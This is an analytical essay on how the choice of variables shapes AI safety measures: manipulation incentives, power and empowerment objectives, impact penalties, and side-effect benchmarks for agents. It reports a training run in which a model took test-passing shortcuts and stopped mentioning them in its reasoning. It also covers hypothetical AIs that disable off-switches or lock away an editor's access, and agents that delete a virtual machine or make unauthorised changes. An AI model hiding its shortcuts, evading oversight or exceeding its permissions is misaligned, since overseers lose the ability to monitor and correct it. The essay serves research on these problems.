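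For example, suppose a user with moderate opinions clicks on three of every ten moderate posts and two of every ten extreme ones. Moderate posts leave the user's opinions unchanged, but extreme posts make them extreme, after which the user clicks on five of every ten extreme posts. The system therefore gets the most clicks by showing extreme posts, five for every ten posts. If it showed the same posts but the user's opinions stayed moderate, as they would have with moderate posts, it would get only two. The difference of three clicks shows that the system benefits from changing the user's opinions.

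Everitt and colleagues also consider a system whose reward is the number of clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. The posts then can't affect the reward by changing those opinions. In the example, extreme posts would earn two predicted clicks and moderate posts three, so the system would choose moderate posts. The user's opinions could still change under this design. If two sets of posts had equal predicted clicks but only one made users more extreme, the reward would give the system no reason to avoid that set.

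The analysis can identify this incentive only if the diagram has a separate variable for later opinions. If engineers draw a single arrow from posts to clicks, they learn only that the system has an incentive to influence clicks, which they already knew. The choice of variables also affects who appears to be in control. The user seems to choose freely among the posts on offer when clicks are the only outcome, but including opinions shows that the system has also influenced what the user will choose.

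Merging variables can produce the opposite error. Suppose the posts change users' political opinions but those opinions don't affect clicks, while users' spare time affects clicks but the posts don't affect their spare time. Then no path runs from posts to clicks through either variable. If engineers merge them into one variable called "state of the user", they have to draw an arrow from posts to that variable and another from it to clicks. The coarse diagram then permits an incentive that the detailed one rules out.

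### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also penalise the wrong variable by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. Three measures changed during training, and each one alone would suggest something different:

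| Measure | Change during training | What it would suggest alone |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% | Shortcuts became much rarer |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% | Shortcuts became more common |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% | The model became less open, whether or not it took more shortcuts |

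These figures are roughly consistent if the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 89 were mentioned in the reasoning and 11 were not. By the end there would be 126, with about 80 mentioned and 46 not. Mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only about a tenth, while unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

The 61% fall in terms for shortcuts is therefore too large to come only from shortcuts that the model stopped mentioning. The model may also have used fewer of these terms for each shortcut it mentioned, or written less about shortcuts it considered but didn't take. Someone who treated 61% as the fall in openly discussed shortcuts, and combined it with the shares in the last row, would wrongly conclude that shortcuts of all kinds had fallen by almost half.

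The developers wanted to distinguish solutions that took shortcuts from those that didn't, but a penalty on the reasoning depends on whether the reasoning reveals a shortcut. A model can therefore avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by not mentioning it.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. But the comparison Cheng quotes covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the penalty also caused the 26% rise. Shortcuts could have become more common in the comparable run too.

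### Rewarding an AI for the influence people have

Some researchers propose rewarding an AI for leaving people in control, which requires a measure of control. Empowerment, the greatest influence a person's actions could have, is a popular candidate. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares it with two measures that take people's goals into account.

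One measure is Heitzig and Potham's individual power, which depends on how likely a person would be to attain each goal on a list if they pursued it. The other is goal revelation, the average number of bits an observer learns about the person's goal by watching what happens.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that these measures form a chain, in which each quantity is at most as large as the next:

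1. a minimum calculated from individual power,
2. goal revelation,
3. the information that the person's actual actions carry into events,
4. empowerment.

The first link holds because an observer can guess that whichever goal came about was the one the person wanted. If people usually get what they pursue, this guess is usually right, and Fano's inequality converts its accuracy into a minimum number of bits that events must carry about the goal. The second link holds because a goal can affect events only through what the person does. The third holds because empowerment is a maximum over every possible way of acting, including the actual one.

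For example, suppose there are two equally likely goals, and people attain whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, they fail in the same way whichever goal they pursued. Events then reveal 0.9 bits about the goal, because they identify it completely unless the attempt fails. The calculated minimum is only 0.53 bits, because the calculation uses just the chance of success.

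None of the links works in reverse. A person can have a great deal of empowerment without being able to attain any goal, as a second example shows. A person has three steps in which to enter one of four rooms, flip one of seven switches at a time, or wait. Each goal is to reach a particular room, and the switches are irrelevant to all of them. A robot can either make the switches work and block the rooms, or open the rooms and freeze the switches:

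| Robot's choice | Sequences the person can produce | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work, rooms blocked | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Rooms open, switches frozen | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

With the switches working, the person has eight distinguishable options at each step: seven switches, or doing nothing. With the rooms open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three times, or stay outside throughout. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the switches over the rooms by a margin of 5.3 bits, even though that choice blocks every goal. Adding switches or steps can make the margin arbitrarily large.

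A coarser outcome variable fixes this example. If we record only which room the person ends up in, if any, empowerment falls to 0 with the rooms blocked and to log₂ 5 (about 2.32 bits) with them open. A robot that maximised this version would open the rooms. But whoever chooses the variable has to know that the rooms matter and the switches don't, and empowerment was supposed to make such information about goals unnecessary.

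Coarsening doesn't help with the paper's other counterexample, an interface with its controls swapped. Suppose each of the two buttons in a lift leads to the other button's floor 90% of the time, and the lift breaks down otherwise. People who keep pressing the button labelled with the floor they want never reach it. An observer who knows about the swap still learns just as much about their goals, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits while the chance of attaining either goal falls from 90% to 0%.

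Empowerment doesn't change either, because swapping the buttons only renames the results. People could still reach either floor if they knew about the swap, and real passengers would probably work it out after a few rides. The chance of attaining a goal is zero only because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues keep the person's behaviour the same when the controls change. In earlier work, Reddy and colleagues assume that people's commands become more erratic when controls are unintuitive, and they add a term to the objective that favours controls people can use consistently.

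Swapped controls and irrelevant switches are deliberately extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in random simulations. They generated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each with random probabilities of leading to five outcomes, and each outcome was a possible goal. The person always took the action most likely to achieve the goal.

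The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the minimum calculated from individual power was 0.274 bits. Most of the 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal remained, mainly because chance affected the outcomes. Only 0.138 bits came from different goals leading to the same action.

The same state scored highest on empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on goal revelation and the calculated minimum in 41.8%. Picking at random from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin toss. The state with the highest calculated minimum was also, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But the simulations favoured agreement because every outcome was a possible goal and no controls were swapped, which ruled out both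 problems above. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

The calculated minimum needs to know how people would fare with goals they don't currently have, which ordinary usage records can't show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore give another lower bound on goal revelation that works from records of what people wanted and what they got:

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

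Here P is how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and Q is the fraction of all listed goals that an average outcome satisfies. If people attain their goal 80% of the time and the average outcome satisfies two goals out of ten, the bound is 1.2 bits. A system that always blocked the pursued goal while satisfying two others would still score 0.32 bits, so readers need the success rate to interpret the bound.

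They recommend this bound for monitoring, not training, because "rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement". The accidental penalty at Google is an example of this. They also don't recommend any of their other quantities as a safe objective by itself.

### Counting the goals people can attain

Heitzig and Potham argue that power is the ability to attain a wide range of goals. In their model, a goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. The person's capability C for a goal is the probability of reaching it if they pursued it, reduced by a discount for delay. The person's individual power is then

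I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum is over all the goals on the list. ζ is a number greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty and without delay has log₂ k bits of power, so four such goals give 2 bits.

The AI needs a model of how people behave when pursuing each goal, but it doesn't need to know which goal anyone has. Heitzig and Potham see this as an advantage over methods that try to learn people's goals, because goals change and are hard to identify from behaviour.

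The formula follows from axioms about how to combine capabilities. The first group of axioms leads to a sum with one term for each goal. Under neutrality, only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. Adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Under independence, a goal that a person is equally able to attain in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives them more power.

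Another axiom, concerning reliability, is that moving some capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase power. This requires ζ to be greater than 1. Choosing between two certain outcomes therefore gives more power than choosing between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the choice between certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power. The choice between coin tosses, with four different outcomes in total, gives 0 bits, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

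Two final axioms determine the rest of the formula. Delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power. If a person has two unrelated areas of choice, their power over combinations must be the sum of their power in each area. For example, someone who can choose from two drinks and four meals has eight combinations, and log₂ 8 = log₂ 2 + log₂ 4.

Unlike empowerment, the measure can take human error into account. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham model a person who is more likely to pick the wrong option when there are more to choose from, and calculate that their robot would offer about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where b measures how reliably the person chooses. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19.

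Because every goal counts equally, gains elsewhere can outweigh the loss of one important kind of control. In one example, a robot helps a person attain various goals and can also disable the buttons that pause or destroy it. The possible goals include destroying the robot. For most settings of the model, the robot disables the destroy button because destroying the robot would permanently reduce the person's power over everything else. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless the person would press it too often or relies too heavily on the robot's help.

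Increasing one person's power can reduce another's. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27–56% of simulated environments. Heitzig and Potham try to prevent this with a formula for combining people's power that gives extra weight to whoever has the least, with the amount set by a parameter ξ. If ξ = 1 and two people each have 1 bit of power, no gain for one can make up for the other losing that bit.

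### Splitting and merging goals

Heitzig and Potham's axioms compare situations using a fixed list of goals. We can apply their formula directly to see what happens when the list becomes finer or coarser. If we split a goal with capability C into two goals with capabilities c₁ and c₂, the person's power rises if c₁^ζ + c₂^ζ is greater than C^ζ, and falls if it is less.

Someone who is certain to get a hot drink has a capability of C = 1 for that goal, which can be split into getting tea and getting coffee. If the person can choose the drink, C is 1 for each, and the sum for this goal rises from 1 to 2. If a machine picks the drink at random, C is ½ for each, and with ζ = 2 the sum falls to ½. The sum would stay at 1 if C were about 0.71 for each drink. Splitting a goal therefore raises the score when people can reliably control which of the new outcomes they get and lowers it when they can't,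 even though the split doesn't change their situation.

The same calculation works for the journal, although Heitzig and Potham don't consider a case like it. Suppose the AI is supposed to serve the editor, and the editor's possible goals are to get each value of some outcome variable. The AI can either pick wordings at random or use whichever wording the editor requests. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, the editor's power is:

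| Editor's possible goals | Number of goals | AI picks at random | AI follows requests | Gain from following requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verdict | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Each verdict and tone | 4 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Each wording | 8 | −3 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| Each exact text | 16 | −2 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits |

The scores can be negative because none of these goals is satisfied before the journal publishes a notice. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to satisfy at least one goal, which prevents negative scores, but they drop this rule when comparing their measure with empowerment.

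If the list of goals contains only verdicts, an AI that maximised the editor's power would have no reason to follow requests about wording. If it contains wordings or exact texts, following those requests adds 6 bits to the editor's power. An objective intended to leave people in control can therefore train an AI either to share control over the wording or to keep it, depending on which outcome variable the designers choose.

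Heitzig and Potham noticed one problem of this kind in an earlier version of their theory. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they warn against making each state a separate goal, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". Suppose the AI follows the editor's requests, and the world model starts to distinguish which of the journal's sixteen random servers published each text. There are now 256 detailed results, and the editor can attain each with probability 1/16. If every result is a goal, the editor's power falls from 4 bits to 0.

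If each goal is instead a set of results, such as "this text from any server", the editor's power stays at 4 bits. This matches the earlier finding about Cartesian frames, where adding detail to a description didn't affect who could ensure a given set of results. With sets as goals, the score therefore doesn't change when the world model becomes more detailed, provided the goals don't become more detailed too.

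The list of goals must also leave out trivial distinctions, or the problem with the switches returns. Suppose the list includes reaching each of the four rooms and ending with each possible pattern of the seven switches. With the rooms blocked, the person can produce 64 patterns in three steps, which gives 6 bits of power. With the rooms open and the switches frozen, the person can attain only the four rooms and the unchanged pattern, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. A robot that maximised this measure would therefore block the rooms, as would one that maximised empowerment. Neutrality rules out adjusting for the fact that people care more about rooms than about switch patterns.

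An AI that could influence its own list of goals could raise the editor's measured power by changing how finely the goals are divided. At the journal, an AI that picked wordings at random could raise that power from −2 bits to 1 by merging the sixteen exact texts into two verdicts, without giving the editor any new ability. An AI that already followed requests could instead split the goals that the editor can reliably attain into ever finer ones.

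Heitzig and Potham call for independent testing of such failures. They say that choosing how detailed the world model is and which goals to include could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. They also mention a version of their measure that doesn't need a separate list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximising this kind of objective "can game that choice" of goals, and they leave the details and a proposed fix to a companion paper.

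If the AI couldn't change the list of goals, it couldn't raise its score by merging or splitting them. The designers would still have to decide which distinctions should count as separate goals, and the axioms don't help because they assume the list is already fixed. The designers could ask editors whether the difference between wordings 3 and 4 matters to them, but the measure would then depend partly on people's actual preferences, which it was meant to avoid.

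## Measuring an AI system's impact

When a reward omits something important, designers can subtract a penalty for side effects, which are any changes the agent makes to the world beyond the task itself. To calculate the penalty, they have to measure how much the world has changed, and so decide which differences count, even though the penalty seems to save them from listing everything people care about.

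### Billions of variables

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) begin with the fact that whatever an AI does or fails to do affects the positions of particles, and that these differences compound over time. At that level of detail, a spam filter changes the entire future whether it deletes one message or shuts down the internet.

They want the second to count as a large impact and the first as a small one. Their AI maximises

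U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on u but not on R, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by doing the task enormously well.

The impact measure R compares a world where the AI is turned on (X) with one where it isn't (¬X). Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the signal to start the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The comparison then resembles a randomised trial, because chance alone decides whether the AI runs.

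If we describe worlds in full detail, each one either contains the running AI (X) or doesn't (¬X), so no world is possible under both. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore group worlds into cells, where two worlds share a cell if they have the same values for a large number of varied measurements. Examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect to need millions or billions of these variables to constrain a very powerful AI, so that it couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

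If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

R = max_w |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

which is the largest change in the probability of any cell. Nobody has to measure the variables precisely, because the AI only estimates how the probabilities would differ.

The AI's own electricity consumption can't be one of the variables. It would be zero with the AI off and positive with the AI on, so no cell would be possible in both cases. Even an AI that did nothing would then seem to change the probability of every cell that could occur. The whole county's electricity consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to notice among ordinary fluctuations.

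Using probabilities also deals with large effects that nobody could have foreseen. In another of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast on election day for an unpredictable voter. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins by that one vote. By the simple test for causing an event, the breakfast made a difference to who won. But Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count it as high impact, because many minor things could have swung such a close election.

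Suppose the AI estimates that Alice has a 50% chance of winning the election whether or not it is turned on. The election result then adds nothing to the penalty. But if the AI could foresee that the apricots at breakfast would raise her chance to 90%, that change of 40 percentage points would add to the penalty. The measured impact of an action therefore depends on what the AI can predict as well as on what the action does.

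Armstrong and Levinstein argue that each added variable makes it harder for an AI to find a harmful plan that escapes the penalty. This is true if we check each variable separately, but not if we apply their formula to whole cells. Suppose there are N unrelated yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes" without the AI, and the AI raises every one of those chances to 90%:

| Number of variables | Largest change in any one cell | Largest change in any set of cells |
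|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | Over 0.999 |

With 100 variables, every cell is so improbable, with or without the AI, that no cell's probability can change much, so the penalty is almost zero even though the AI has transformed this world. The last column avoids this problem by using the largest change in the probability of any set of cells, which statisticians call the total variation distance. This distance never falls when variables are added or rises when cells are merged. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their formula could also work, and the near-zero penalty here is a good reason to use one.

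Several AIs can have a large impact together even if each has a low penalty. In Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme for getting useful work out of low-impact AIs, one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate for a laser that could deflect an asteroid, and another calculates the vertical one. Each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is turned off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can give the correct coordinate and still count as having a low impact, although together they save the Earth. The journal's editor and AI were in a similar position when neither alone could influence whether the tone suited the verdict. Armstrong and Levinstein intend the combined effect in the asteroid case, but they warn that a series of low-impact AIs could also have a large impact that nobody wanted.

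### What an agent can still reach

Later researchers measured what an agent can still do after an action. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the agent's current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Their penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

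where the sum is over every state x and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from s to x. In another version, states that take longer to reach count for less. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability across all states.

An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because neither can be undone. An average over states gives a higher penalty for a hundred vases because more states become unreachable.

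The choice of baseline matters too. In one of the researchers' test environments, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer eating it, because eating is irreversible. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted solves this, but an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt may then collect its reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The best results came from a "stepwise" baseline, where the comparison at each step is with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action.

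Krakovna and colleagues also explain why penalising a loss of empowerment would miss some side effects. If an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, it may be able to reach as many states as before, so its empowerment may not change. But it can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, and relative reachability counts that loss.

The stepwise baseline comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who replace states with goals. The designer supplies extra reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent doesn't pursue. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then did its best for that reward, counting later rewards for less. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

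PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight of the penalty. SCALE can be the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty a fraction of what the agent could otherwise attain. Turner and colleagues call this method attainable utility preservation.

Unlike the basic version of relative reachability, attainable utility preservation penalises gains in an agent's ability as well as losses. If the agent expects its operators to switch it off, disabling the off-switch would increase its ability to attain almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

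Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, where the side effects included pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. The extra rewards assigned each state a random number between 0 and 1, so they contained no information about what people wanted. Agents using the full method still behaved well in all five worlds, and in the crate world a simpler version needed only five random rewards. Relative reachability failed in two worlds. The researchers attribute the failures to its baseline and its focus on losses, and expect it to pass in all five worlds if it used their choices for both.

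### One room described at three levels of detail

Both penalties depend on how the designers divide the world into states. Suppose a robot has to cross a room that contains a vase and a radio with a volume dial. Squeezing past on the left breaks the vase, while squeezing past on the right jams the dial at its current setting. If the robot does neither, it can still turn the dial to any setting and break the vase later.

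The designers might leave the dial out of the description, record only "quiet" or "loud", or distinguish ten settings. If the robot has unlimited time, and we average over many random rewards like those of Turner and colleagues, the penalties before weighting are:

| Dial settings recorded | Relative reachability: break vase | Relative reachability: jam dial | Attainable utility: break vase | Attainable utility: jam dial |
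|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With ten dial settings and a vase that is either intact or broken, there are twenty states. Breaking the vase leaves ten within the robot's reach, a loss of half, and jamming the dial leaves two, a loss of nine-tenths. Attainable utility depends on the best state that the robot can reach. If each state's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of k states has an average utility of k/(k + 1). Breaking the vase lowers this average from 20/21 to 10/11, a fall of about 5%, while jamming the dial lowers it to 2/3, a fall of 30%.

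The robot does the same damage in every row. Both penalties favour saving the vase when the description leaves out the dial, but favour saving the dial when the description includes its ten settings. Splitting the states gives the dial more weight, even though nobody decided it was more important.

Detail that the robot can't affect instead lowers the relative reachability penalties. Suppose the description also distinguishes ten wallpaper patterns, and the robot can't change the wallpaper. There are now ten times as many states, but the robot can still reach only as many as before. The relative reachability penalties fall to a tenth of what they were, so the designers would need to multiply the penalty's weight by ten to get the same behaviour. The attainable utility penalties stay the same, because they depend only on states within reach.

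Designers can also choose the extra rewards deliberately. If the only extra reward is for an intact vase, breaking the vase has a penalty of 1 and jamming the dial has a penalty of 0, however many dial settings the description includes. A goal that covers a set of states keeps its meaning when the description divides those states more finely, as in the previous section's measures of human power. But to choose this reward, the designers have to know that the vase matters.

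Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care much more about reaching some states than others. The weights could correct the bias towards the dial, but they would have to change whenever the designers split or merged states.

### World states or attainable goals

Krakovna later listed irrelevant detail as her greatest concern about impact measures. She argued that in the real world, heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules would dominate a measure that didn't account for human values. Random rewards would mostly favour particular arrangements of air molecules. An agent that couldn't perceive molecules would avoid this problem, because it would treat all their arrangements as the same. But designers might still want it to notice some things that people can't perceive, such as poisonous gas.

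Describing only large objects doesn't solve the problem. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review an argument about an AI whose actions very slightly unbalance the Earth, which would noticeably change the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Naiff and Goel conclude that measuring impact requires some account of what people care about.

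Alexander Turner, who co-wrote *Conservative Agency*, rejects the comparison of world states altogether. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he argues that an event has an impact on people when it changes how well they can attain their goals. Losing your keys or failing a critical exam moves very little matter but can greatly affect what you can do. A commenter on the post gives the opposite example of moving a pile of money from the Moon to Alpha Centauri, an enormous physical change that makes almost no difference to someone who couldn't have reached the money on the Moon anyway.

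Turner also answers the worry about air molecules by arguing that almost any goal is easier to attain with more resources and more freedom to act, so a large gain or loss of power should show up even under strange goals. The example of the robot's room partly supports him. An accident that left the robot unable to change anything would have an attainable utility penalty of 0.25, 0.38 and 0.48 in the three rows of the table, each at least as high as the penalties for the vase and the dial in that row. The choice of states affects the ranking of the two smaller accidents much more than that of a total loss of power.

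His position still requires a choice of variables, however. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* accepts that a description can't be "ridiculous", for example by treating everything as a single state, and asks only that it can represent what a person cares about. That rules out some descriptions that are too coarse but none that are too fine. The random rewards worked in the grid worlds, but those worlds contained only a few objects, which the researchers had already chosen.

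The same commenter describes how people revise their categories when they can do new things. Landowners once owned everything above their land to an indefinite height. This caused no difficulty until aeroplanes were invented, when the law had to distinguish between heights it had treated alike. This is a good argument for letting an agent's description change with the actions available, but such changes would also alter the penalties, as they did for the robot.

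Other commenters doubted that an AI could calculate its impact on people without first learning their values in detail. One reply was that errors in the extra goals might do less damage than errors in the main reward, because the agent only tries not to affect those goals. Another commenter pointed out that someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy. An AI that tried to preserve how well this person expects to achieve that goal could succeed by deceiving them. Turner replied that the theory explains why people find events important and is not yet precise enough to serve as an AI's objective.

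The theory concerns what people can attain, but *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that the formula for attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Suppose the journal's AI moves the referees' reports to a folder that only it can open. If it could already read the reports, its abilities may hardly change, so its penalty would be close to zero even though the editor has lost access. An objective based on human power would count that loss if its list of goals included access to the reports.

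Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent that faces a penalty for becoming more powerful builds a second agent to gain the power instead. The formula covers only the first agent's abilities, so it may miss the change. A penalty for becoming less powerful doesn't have this loophole, because building a second agent doesn't restore what the first one has lost.

### Baselines, butterflies and weights

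*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an example of an outcome variable that is too coarse. An AI runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the total mass of waste released. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one reaction produces 10 kilograms of toxic waste and another produces 15 kilograms of harmless oxygen for the same output. The AI will choose the toxic reaction, because the penalty depends only on mass. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because any positive weight favours the toxic reaction, and a high enough weight leads the AI to shut the plant.

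A finer description has its own drawback when small actions have large, unpredictable effects, as they do in the weather. Every action then leads to a very different state from inaction, so a strong penalty discourages the agent from doing anything. Coarser features help, but Lindner and colleagues note that a small action can still change something as coarse as the weather. An advanced agent might also refine its own description of the world to make better predictions, and the designers would then no longer control how detailed that description is.

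They suggest returning to probabilities. A measure could compare the probability of each state with and without the agent's actions, averaging over all other disturbances, instead of comparing the agent's path with one particular alternative. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's treatment of the breakfast. The measure would not penalize an agent for a storm that was equally likely either way, unless the agent could predict the storm.

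Choosing a baseline is difficult at any level of granularity. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a self-driving car on a motorway, because the car would crash. An agent should also undo some of its earlier actions but not others. An agent that rescues a vase shouldn't put it back on the belt, but one that opens the front door to go shopping should close it again before the wind knocks something over. The stepwise baseline gives no reason to undo either action. It can also mismeasure the impact of plans with several steps, because later effects are often estimated as if the agent did nothing after its current action. A jump, for example, would be evaluated as if the agent couldn't prepare for its landing.

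The weight of the penalty is hard to set safely. One method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single small reduction could take the AI straight from inactivity to danger. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a good one. They prove that, under mild conditions, this keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target. Someone must still define a bad outcome, and raising the weight after a first disaster can't undo it.

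Their method also replaces the Q-values in Turner and colleagues' formula with any scores that can compare an action with a cautious alternative, including scores from smaller language models, so it can be used outside grid worlds. The older measures require information about the state of the world, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives this as a reason they are difficult to apply to advanced agents in open-ended settings.

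### Side effects of language-model agents

Agents that work in real software can cause the kind of damage these measures are meant to prevent. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reports that GPT-5 mistakenly deleted a virtual machine, an irreversible action, in a test with Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Recent evaluations mostly check for specific side effects rather than calculate a general measure of impact, so their results depend on which effects the researchers count.

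*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked whether each model had completed the request and whether it had changed anything without authorisation. In one task, a user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint. Four of the models sent the reply but also added an unrequested comment to a linked internal ticket.

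Overall, the models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. The rate falls to 13.3% if we forgive extra changes to an item that the model had permission to change, and to 7.6% if we count only changes visible outside the workplace. The choice can also affect which model looks safer:

| Model | Runs with any unauthorised change | Runs with an externally visible one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17.4% | 6.0% |
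| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 8.0% |

GLM-5 does better on the first measure and GPT-5.4-mini on the second. But each model attempted each task only once, so the second comparison is between about 12 runs and 16, and chance could easily explain the difference. The larger differences between models are less likely to be due to chance. For example, Qwen 3.5 Plus had several times the rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro on both measures.

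People don't always agree on what a request authorises. Three annotators judged 106 of the possible changes and reached no clear majority on 28. For the other 78, the majority judgement matched the program's in 72 cases.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for harm that agents cause while succeeding at coding tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it. The output is correct, but the user has lost the contents of a file they never asked the agent to change.

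Leading agents completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without the harm the researchers were checking for. The first figure alone would suggest that the agents were almost ready to work alone. The second doesn't estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the tasks until a weaker agent succeeded and caused harm, then kept the 150 best examples. They also tested for only one designated harm in each task, so an agent that passed could still have damaged something else.

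Some proposals for regulation would reduce impact to a single number. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by their causal impact on a scale from 0 to 1, with the highest grade for those that can reshape their environment "across multiple dimensions". The journal's AI would be hard to grade this way because it completely controls the wording of every notice but has no effect on any verdict. Its grade would depend on the weight assigned to wording and to verdicts.

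### What headline figures leave out

Medical trials avoid some of these difficulties because they name their outcomes in advance and compare groups that differ only by chance. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

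The same result could be reported in a headline as a rise of 6.7 percentage points in detection or as a fall of about a quarter in the share of cancers missed, from 26.2% to 19.5%. The second sounds more impressive, but it also seems hard to reconcile with a fall of only 12% in cancers found between screenings.

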